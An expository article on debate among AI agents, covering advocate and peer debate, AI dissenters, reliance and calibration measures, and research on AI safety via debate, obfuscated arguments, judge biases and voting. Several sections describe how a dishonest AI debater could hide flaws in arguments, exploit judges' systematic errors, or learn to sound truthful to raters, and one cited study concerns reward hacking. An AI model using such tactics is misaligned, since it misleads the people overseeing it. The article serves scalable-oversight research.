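# Debate among AI agents and its effect on human decisions

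## What debate among AI agents is and how its effect is measured

In debate among AI agents, AI models argue over a question, with one another or with people, before a person, a group or another model settles it. An agent here is an AI model that has a role, such as advocate or critic, and can exchange messages with other models or with people. The word "debate" covers work with quite different aims. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates debates that help a judge assess answers from debates in which models revise their own answers to produce a better one. Other researchers place an agent in a human discussion to argue against whatever the group is about to agree on. Readers can easily mistake evidence that one kind of debate works for evidence that another does.

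### One decision, three arrangements

Suppose the director of a clinic has a week to decide whether to buy a software tool that screens photographs of the retina for early signs of diabetic eye disease. The vendor has sent a long trial report, but the director knows little statistics.

In advocate debate, the clinic assigns one agent to argue for buying and another to argue against, regardless of what either model would have answered if asked directly. The director, as judge, reads the debate and decides. Both agents have the whole trial report, but she sees only their arguments and the lines they quote. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created the same gap in their experiment. Their debaters, mostly people, had read an entire short story, while the judge saw only arguments and brief passages that the software marked as genuine quotations.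 The two sides wrote opening statements independently, then took turns, and the judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used AI debaters and fixed the length at three rounds. The arrangement comes from *AI safety via debate*, in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

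In peer debate, no agent is assigned a side. Three agents each answer the clinic's question alone, then see the others' answers and reasons and are asked to update their own. After a round or two they usually agree. The director gets a joint answer, and unless she asks for the transcript, she may never learn that one of the three initially opposed the purchase. She keeps decision authority, the power to choose which option the clinic takes, but the agents have settled much of the question before she sees it. An early source for the method is *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which mostly used three copies of one model and two rounds. Its experiments had no one in the director's role and scored the joint answer itself.

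When an agent is assigned to dissent, or play devil's advocate, humans do most of the talking. The clinic's three partners discuss the purchase in a group chat, and an agent reads along and objects when they seem to be agreeing too fast. Only the partners vote. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar setup in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, with groups of three choosing among job candidates. Members could identify the best candidate only by sharing facts that each held alone, a design called a hidden profile. After each new message, one model scored from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to send a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's-advocate message. If the highest score passed 70, another model wrote that message. Some groups had a shared facilitator whose messages everyone saw, while in others each member had a private one. The AI didn't know which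 candidate was correct in either case.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a version of the AI dissenter in which a member of the minority privately sends it counterarguments, and it paraphrases and posts them as if they were its own. At the clinic, that member might be the junior partner who doesn't want to contradict the founder. Groups appointed dissenters before language models existed. The literature behind *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), another design for an AI devil's advocate, includes experiments that compared appointed dissenters with people who sincerely disagreed.

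People now assemble "councils" of this kind from ordinary chatbots. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small program that puts one question to several companies' models, has them review and rank one another's work, and has a "Chairman" model write the final response; Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces Karpathy's description. In February 2026, Perplexity released a product in which three models answer and a fourth combines their answers, according to Thomson Reuters. In Microsoft's Model Council, GPT and Claude each write a full report, a summary marks where they agree and diverge, and the user makes the final choice. This is a panel (several agents' answers shown together or combined) without debate.

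For a simple version of debate, ABP Live's *Have You Tried This Claude Trick That Makes Five AI Voices Argue* offers a prompt that makes a single Claude chat play five advisers and end with one verdict. Because all five voices come from one model, they are prone to making the same mistakes, known as correlated errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to a Duke University guide (2026), councils improve the process around an answer and help to organise expertise but don't replace it.

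### Ten decisions

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure whether debate improves human decisions. A clinic deciding whether to buy a screening tool has no known correct answer, so experiments use comprehension questions about stories, health claims that experts have checked, or old records with known outcomes. Applying the results to the clinic's decision requires judging how similar the tasks are.

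Usually, a person answers alone, sees the agents' output, and then answers again. Here are ten invented yes-or-no decisions that a director might make this way. In each one, the agents give a joint answer.

| Decision | First answer | Agents' answer | Final answer | Confidence in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 90% |
| 2 | right | right | right | 90% |
| 3 | right | right | right | 90% |
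| 4 | right | right | right | 80% |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | 70% |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong | 80% |
| 7 | wrong | right | right | 80% |
| 8 | wrong | right | right | 70% |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 90% |

Accuracy rises from six right to seven. That gain of one conceals three changes of answer: the director corrected herself on decisions 7 and 8 and talked herself out of a right answer on decision 6. Rahman and colleagues count these separately, as beneficial and harmful updates. The beneficial rate is the share of wrong first answers that became right, here two of four. The harmful rate is the share of right first answers that became wrong, one of six. (They also report such changes as a share of all sessions, which would make the harmful figure one in ten. The two are easy to confuse.)

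Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. The agents were wrong on decisions 5, 6 and 10, and the director's final answer matched theirs on two of the three. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right. The director did this on decision 9, one of the seven times the agents were right.

In decision 10, however, she held the wrong answer before she saw any advice, so it isn't clear that she relied on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found the field split over such cases. Ten studies counted cases like decision 10 as overreliance. Another ten looked only at decisions where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and used two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right and the person is wrong. She switched in two of the three decisions of this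 kind (7, 8 and 9). Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. She kept hers in one of two (5 and 6). These are better measures of how the advice affected her, but the broader count is still useful because decision 10 is a mistake that the agents failed to catch.

Two cruder measures are also common. The agreement fraction is how often the final answer matches the AI's, which is eight of ten here. The switch fraction is how often a person who started with a different answer switches to the AI's, which is three of five here. Neither depends on who was right, so a director who obeyed the agents blindly would score ten of ten and five of five. When several advisers disagree, researchers also need a rule for which answer counts as the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) uses the majority's answer, so in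 its results reliance on a panel means going along with most of it.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Our director's confidence averages 80 per cent and she is right 70 per cent of the time, so she is overconfident. The usual summary number is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

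Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Decision 1 adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the sum, while decision 10, made with the same confidence in a wrong answer, adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The ten terms sum to 2.10, so $B = 2.10/10 = 0.21$. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

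The Brier score reflects more than calibration. A director who said 70 per cent on every decision and got seven out of ten right would be perfectly calibrated, yet would also score exactly 0.21. The overconfident director in our example matches that score because she is somewhat surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones. So a lower Brier score after a debate may mean better calibration, a better sense of which answers are likely to be wrong, or more right answers. Telling these apart requires plotting confidence against accuracy, as Rahman and colleagues also do.

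Michael and colleagues scored their judges differently, taking the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the correct answer and subtracting 0.05 each time the judge prolonged the debate. Like the Brier score, the logarithm rewards judges for stating what they believe, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A judge who gives the correct answer a 10 per cent chance scores about −3.3 before any deductions, and the score keeps falling without limit as that probability approaches zero.

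### Compared with what

The director's improvement from six to seven is measured against her own first answers. She might have improved just by thinking twice, so a careful experiment also includes people who get no help. Córdova and colleagues compared their facilitated groups with groups left alone, because most groups meet without a facilitator. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to install a facilitator, but it can't isolate the value of dissent, because the facilitator also wrote summaries and nudged quiet members.

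Experiments on advocate debate mostly compare it with what Michael and colleagues call consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues to the judge for one assigned answer. A coin toss decides whether that answer is the right one. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word allowance to match the amount of argument in a debate. At the clinic, one agent would be told at random to argue for or against buying, and the director would know that it may be arguing for the wrong side.

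Michael and colleagues don't recommend consultancy as a way to get advice. They designed it as a worst case of a common training method, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters can't tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Consultancy makes that danger explicit, and the coin toss makes consultancy comparable to a debate, where one side is always right and the other always wrong.

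Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. A judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time, while one who always believed an ordinary adviser with 70 per cent accuracy would be right 70 per cent of the time. Consultancy can even make judges less accurate, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where the accuracy of judges who faced a consultant fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. When debate beats consultancy, an opponent has protected the judge against an expert who may be arguing for a falsehood. That leaves open whether the director should pay for two agents when she could have one ordinary adviser.

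*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a variant called "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each side but neither advocate has seen the other's. Since the judge also hears both sides in a debate, any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from rebuttal.

Tsuchiya and Baba gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. They chose AIs that were each right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, so a larger panel could not help people more just by including a more accurate AI.

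Studies of peer debate need to compare it with a majority vote, which takes the answer most agents gave without discussion. Du and colleagues compared debate with both a majority vote and a single agent. Debate among three agents could beat a single agent just because it involves more attempts, so only the comparison with the vote shows whether discussion helped. The budgets should also match, because three agents who answer and then revise produce twice as many responses as three who answer once. Qian cites comparisons at equal budgets in which the better method changed with the size of the budget.

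### A better answer and a better decision

In the table, the agents were right on seven of the ten decisions, and so was the director in her final answers. She did better than in her first answers, but no better than the agents alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing such results with three benchmarks: the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible use of the information in both. Either the director's first answer or the agents' answer was right on nine of the decisions, but getting all nine right would require knowing whom to trust each time. The best fixed rule based only on who gave which answer is to side with the agents in every disagreement, which gets seven right.

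Debate can improve the agents' answers without improving the person's decisions, and the reverse can also happen. If another round of peer debate corrects the agents on decision 10, they now have eight right, but the director still has seven if she keeps her own view. An assigned dissenter might raise a mistaken objection that still helps the partners decide better, because it sends them back to a page of the trial report they had skipped. In advocate debate, the agents have no joint answer, so only the judge's decision can be scored.

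Researchers studying groups also have to decide whose choices count. Córdova and colleagues scored a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. This score depends on agreement as well as accuracy, so a facilitator could raise it by getting the third member to agree with two who were already right.

Researchers who expect AI agents to improve human decisions disagree about why. Some credit debate between opposing advocates, because a person who would not have found the flaw in a false case may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Others think most of the benefit comes from pooling independent answers, which a vote can do without any discussion. A third group values dissent because it makes people think again. Experiments can test points on which they disagree, such as whether rebuttal helps a reader who has already seen both sides, and whether agents who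 revise their answers have met a better argument or are only conforming to other agents' answers. It is also unclear whether a dissenter must be right, or sincere, to be useful. These views lead to conflicting practical advice. For example, a clinic that trusted voting would keep its agents from reading one another's answers, which would rule out debate.

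## The view that opposing advocates help a person find the truth

The case for opposing advocates rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a person can get true answers from agents that know far more than she does, because an opponent will expose false answers.

### The game and the liar's problem

In a debate, two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a judge picks one winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to leave the other's false statements unchallenged. The judge may be much weaker than both agents, but the agents should be evenly matched, since a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent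 can't refute. Irving and colleagues would have one model play both sides.

In their version, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules never force an agent to lie. Researchers who test debate usually assign opposite answers, as the clinic did, to see whether the truthful side wins.

Irving and colleagues built a small game for people that illustrates why an honest debater might win. Two players see a photograph of a cat, which is hidden from the judge. One player says truthfully that it shows a cat, and the other must argue that it shows a dog. The honest player marks a thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that it is an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle as well. Every new lie has to fit the rest of the picture,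 which the honest player can also see. If they disagree about a single pixel, a player can reveal it to the judge. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie.

They also ran a version without people, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. That comparison overstates the benefit of debate a little, because the judge then had to choose between two named digits instead of ten. Much of the honest program's advantage came from making the liar name a false digit in advance. Without that requirement, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest program won 74.4 per cent of the time.

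### One line through a tree of arguments

Hundreds of arguments bear on the clinic director's question. They concern the tool's accuracy, its price, the clinic's old camera and the nurses who would operate it. Each argument has its own counterarguments, and together they form a tree. The whole tree is too large for her to read, but a debate follows a single path through it.

Suppose that Alice, the agent arguing for the purchase, claims that the tool finds 95 of every 100 patients with the disease. Her opponent, Bob, chooses to attack this claim out of many, and says that the figure covers only patients whose photographs the tool managed to grade. Alice answers that it graded nearly all of them. Bob then quotes the trial report's figures. Of the 100 patients with the disease, 20 had photographs that the tool couldn't grade, and it found the disease in 76 of the other 80. The debate has reduced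 a claim about a long report to a division that the director can do herself. She can see that the tool found the disease in 95 per cent of the diseased patients whose photographs it graded but only 76 per cent of all those who had it, so Alice loses the point.

Alice could have made a stronger case by saying that the clinic would send anyone with an ungradable photograph to a specialist, so few of those 20 patients would go undetected. Bob would then have needed an answer. For this reason the debate should continue after the judge first feels sure, until one agent sees that nothing more it can say would change her mind and resigns.

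The director never hears about the price or the camera. On this view she doesn't need to, because Bob would have made a stronger attack if he could, and Alice a stronger defence. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good but can count the score at the end, and a single game between two strong players is evidence about the opening.

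One path can stand in for the tree only if an agent who abandons a line of argument loses it. Alice can't respond to the point about the 76 patients by changing the subject to the price, and Bob needs to refute only one of her points to win, even if she made ten. This is a fair way to test a proof, which fails if any step fails, but a poor way to judge a purchase. A tool that finds 76 cases in 100 may well be worth buying if the clinic now finds 50. To address this, Irving and colleagues suggested that agents state how confident they are in each point, or that one agent sum up all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They were not sure that this gives the right result when the considerations don't simply add up.

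### What the complexity theorem shows

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that makes no mistakes but is limited to polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

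With one adviser, such a judge can settle questions in the class NP, where every true "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. For example, a clinic might ask whether it can draw up a rota that meets all its nurses' requests. Finding the rota may be very hard, but once an adviser supplies one, the judge can check it against each request.

Many questions have no such proof. An adviser who recommends Alaska as the best place for a holiday can't show that nowhere better exists. If a second agent wins by naming a better place, its failure to name one is good evidence for Alaska. Longer debates extend this pattern to questions of the form

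$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Alice can guarantee a win if she has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies in $x_1$, she has an answer $x_2$, and so on, until the judge $H$ sees the question $q$ and the whole exchange and sides with her. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists widely believe that it is far larger. It includes perfect play in board games of limited length and exact counts of enormous collections.

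Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie in each half, and her numbers must add up to 26, so she says 15 up to 50, which is true, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob disputes the second number, so Alice must split that half in the same way. After five more halvings, she is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules for Bob. The judge has done a few additions and one division, without counting the primes. Settling a dispute about the number of primes up to a trillion would take only about 40 halvings.

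The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each agent finds its best statement among a possibly astronomical number, which can take unlimited computing power. The judge must also be right about the small question left at the end, and the agents must be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a debate can, in principle, settle questions much harder than its judge could check alone. Most later criticism concerns the assumptions.

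### Flaws that neither side can find

In the counting debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong, but a real opponent may know that an argument is false without being able to say where the error is. Elizabeth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it had come up in practice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing them, so both agents know she is lying. She then divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. To win, Bob must pick the interval that does, which means factoring the number, and no efficient way to do that is publicly known. A forecast of the clinic's savings that rests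 on 200 small assumptions could hide an error in the same way.

In their remedy, Alice, now the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches something a person can judge. Her reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was.

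Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither agent can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate was off by only a tenth, and if she hides the flaw again one level down, it will be off by about a hundredth. She therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete with a dishonest Alice, on average over many questions, using computing effort comparable to hers, provided each step has only a few sub-claims. Three of them later found an error in the main theorem, caused by the paper's definition of a stable argument, and corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

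The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, have since designed a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim that most papers in a field support some conclusion. Suppose Alice lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting it. If most of the 99 actually don't, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrongly listed. Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her if he checks one at random, and ten random checks would expose her about 19 times in 20. But if Alice lists only 50 papers, a single mistake overturns the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

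They measure sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is roughly 4 for the claim with 66 papers and 50 for the claim with 50. Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least $1/\rho$ at each level, or $1/\rho^d$ in a debate $d$ levels deep. With three levels and $\rho = 4$, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 300 repetitions would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Checking everything would mean examining $99^3$ items, nearly a million. This works well for someone who trains models and can run thousands of debates, but less well for a director with a week to decide.

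In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each agent on every question, whatever the other does. But, as in the earlier protocol, Alice loses even with a true argument if it is delicate. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can essentially improve on theirs. They defend excluding delicate arguments on the ground that one should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being exactly right. That seems reasonable, but it means that when Alice loses, the director learns only that she failed to make her case robustly, not that her conclusion is false.

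Some knowledge may not break into steps. An eye specialist who has seen thousands of photographs may recognise early disease but be unable to give reasons that a layperson could check. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) accept that debate may be unable to establish such truths if it works by breaking claims down. They think protocols with cross-examination might avoid the problem, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

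### Judges who err in predictable ways

All these proofs assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Buhl and colleagues point out that random errors matter little in training, because they average out over many debates. They don't average out for a director who reads only one debate. Systematic errors are a problem in both cases, because a debater that wins by persuading can learn to exploit them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error.

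Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies moved people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Defenders of debate would expect a good opponent to expose these devices, but the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to adapt.

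An AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for debates in which nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong. The rule assumes that she is wrong on at most 1 per cent of questions. One debater, Bob, may then overrule her on any 1 per cent he chooses, and his opponent, Alice, can win only with an argument that holds whichever answers he changes. It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1 per cent should apply to. A judge may err on 1 per cent of the questions people ordinarily ask and still be wrong in most of the debates she sees, because trained debaters steer towards the questions she gets wrong. Her error rate is also hard to measure where nobody has the right answers, although teams of experts with more time could check a sample.

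Another proposal is to use several judges. In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised the possibility of a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. Voudouris, Witte and Akata take up the idea in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argue that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

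A jury helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three jurors each err independently on 20 per cent of questions, the majority errs on 10.4 per cent. If they all err on the same questions, the majority still errs on 20 per cent, and a debater who finds a blind spot in one juror can exploit it in all three. AI judges' mistakes can overlap almost completely. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models tell right answers from wrong ones, and its best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than its best single judge.

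Carro and colleagues tested the jury proposal with debates about little-known scientific and technical subjects. When they grouped people's answers into juries and weighted each vote by the juror's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Most of that gain came from the debate, since individuals in the pooled data reached 61.3 per cent without any vote. Voting didn't reliably improve the accuracy of AI juries, and those with seven members did no better than those with three. Discussion among the jurors raised the accuracy of seven-member AI juries from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when they mixed different models and personas, but juries built from a single model didn't improve. This fits the argument for diversity, though the researchers didn't test whether a diverse jury resists debaters who look for its weaknesses.

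Michael and colleagues argue that debate can be useful even if it leaves some questions unsettled, as long as debaters can't make judges confidently wrong. A director who is still unsure after a debate can wait or ask a specialist.

### What a weaker judge gains from a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when an opponent helps a judge from whom no information is hidden. One AI model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model also acted as a critic, which was free to agree or disagree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was a proposer arguing alone for its own answer, which is a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy.

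The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points |
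|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

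The critic helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points, and the small changes in the other two could be chance. A critic that was better at solving problems didn't always help. Qwen3.5-35B solved many more problems than Qwen3-4B, but its criticism didn't help Qwen3-4B judge solutions. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to a "usable advantage", which requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and once the critic had responded, the judges checked solutions much less and summarised its objection as if it were testimony.

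Neither part of the condition held in those two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough on its own. The three successful pairings also involved the most capable models, and there were only five pairings in total. In the successful pairings, judges approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. A critic could give them something definite, such as an input on which the program fails.

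Judges who read rebuttals did not do measurably better than those who saw only the solution and the critic's opening position. This fits poorly with the theory that successive replies narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. However, if the critic gives an input that breaks a program, the judge can settle that point without further replies. Rebuttals may also matter more for weaker judges, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) seemed to find when they trained models by debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

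These judges were models, so we can't infer from their gains how much a person would gain. Carro and colleagues had the same AI debaters argue before people and before a model, Claude Sonnet 4. The people became more accurate, while the model's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that may be chance. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the model probably knew most of the facts already. A layperson reading a specialist report lacks much of the relevant knowledge, so a competent critic will often know more than she does.

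The other half of the condition is more doubtful for people, who can also mistake an objection for a finding. It depends partly on whether the critic gives them something they can check. If Bob objects that the tool missed 24 of 100 patients, the director can look up the page. If he objects that the trial used the wrong statistical model, she has only his word against Alice's, unless he can reduce the dispute to something she can check.

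## The view that independent answers and a vote do most of the work

Suppose the clinic director asks three agents whether to buy the screening tool, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two will be right 44.1 per cent of the time, so the majority will be right 78.4 per cent of the time without any discussion. With five agents, that rises to 83.7 per cent. Peer debate also starts with several independent answers and usually ends with a vote, so some researchers think most of its benefit comes from combining those answers.

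### Shared mistakes

As with a jury, the gain from voting depends on the agents making different mistakes. Suppose that in half of all cases the three agents give one shared answer, perhaps because they learned from the same sources, and in the other half they answer independently. The shared answer is right 70 per cent of the time and the independent majority 78.4 per cent, which averages to 74.2 per cent. Extra agents help only in the independent half, so even a thousand of them couldn't make the majority right more than 85 per cent of the time.

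Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give a formula for how many independent agents a group with correlated errors is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ measures how correlated their answers are, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. In the example $\rho$ is 0.5, so three agents count as 1.5 independent ones and a hundred count as just under two. The formula comes from an upper limit on the vote's error rate. It shows how quickly the benefit of adding agents shrinks, but it doesn't predict accuracy.

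Several copies of one model can disagree, because a model picks its words partly at random. A vote among copies reduces this random error but not the errors the model makes consistently. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 50 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average is 70 per cent, but a vote among three copies is right only 73.6 per cent of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise that above 75 per cent. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each of three agents has a 40 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

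With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that if independent agents are even slightly more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one, the right answer will almost certainly win a large enough vote.

### A debate in which accuracy stays level

Choi and colleagues also ask what happens to the agents' accuracy when they read one another's answers. Their model works like an urn of coloured balls. Each agent has its own urn, with one colour for each possible answer, and the mix of colours represents its belief. To answer, the agent in effect draws a ball at random. It then reads everyone's answers, its own included, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. (Technically, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, and adding balls is the standard Bayesian way to update it.)

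Suppose each of the three agents starts with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one. After one round, every urn holds 13 balls, and there are four possible results:

| Right answers among the three | Chance | Balls for the right answer | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 10 of 13 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 9 of 13 | 69.2% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8 of 13 | 61.5% |
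| 0 | 2.7% | 7 of 13 | 53.8% |

Weighted by their chances, the new beliefs average exactly 70 per cent. Some debates lead the agents towards the truth and others lead them away, and the two effects cancel. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{t-1}] = p_{i,t-1}$$

Given the contents of all the urns after one round ($\alpha_{t-1}$), agent $i$'s expected belief in the right answer after the next round ($p_{i,t}$) equals its current belief. This holds however many rounds are run.

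The result assumes symmetry, meaning that the agents whose answers an agent reads believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as it does. Otherwise, a weak agent could improve on average by reading stronger agents' answers, and a strong agent could get worse by reading weaker agents' answers. For groups of unequal agents, Choi and colleagues prove that a collective measure of belief stays constant instead.

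A vote before the debate would still be right 78.4 per cent of the time. A vote after one round would be right only 78.0 per cent of the time, because all three agents have now read the same answers and their errors have become correlated. In this model, the whole benefit comes from the vote, and discussion can only reduce it.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that agents count answers and ignore reasons. If one agent writes "don't buy" and another writes "don't buy, because the trial left out a fifth of the patients", the two messages count equally. Whether the theorem describes real debates therefore depends on how much real agents gain from reading reasons.

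Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72 per cent, the best form of debate 73.8 per cent and a vote on the first answers 76.9 per cent. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 per cent. Qwen's gap between voting and debate came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and the debate 76, which was worse than a single copy. Without arithmetic, Qwen's averages would be nearly equal, at 73.4 per cent for debate and 73.2 for voting, but the vote would still lead by about two points with Llama.

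The agents' average individual accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. On formal logic, however, Qwen's average fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent, so debate can also make agents less accurate than the model predicts.

Choi and colleagues then tested a version of debate that would be impossible in practice, in which any agent that reached the right answer had to keep it. Accuracy with Qwen rose as high as 83.6 per cent. So agents often found the right answer during a debate and then either abandoned it or lost the vote. In a version that could be used in practice, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised debate's accuracy to about 76 per cent, still just short of the plain vote.

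### When a reason outweighs a count

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) study AI models that grade answers and check claims, and prove that debate can beat a vote. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) discuss this theorem alongside the one by Choi and colleagues.

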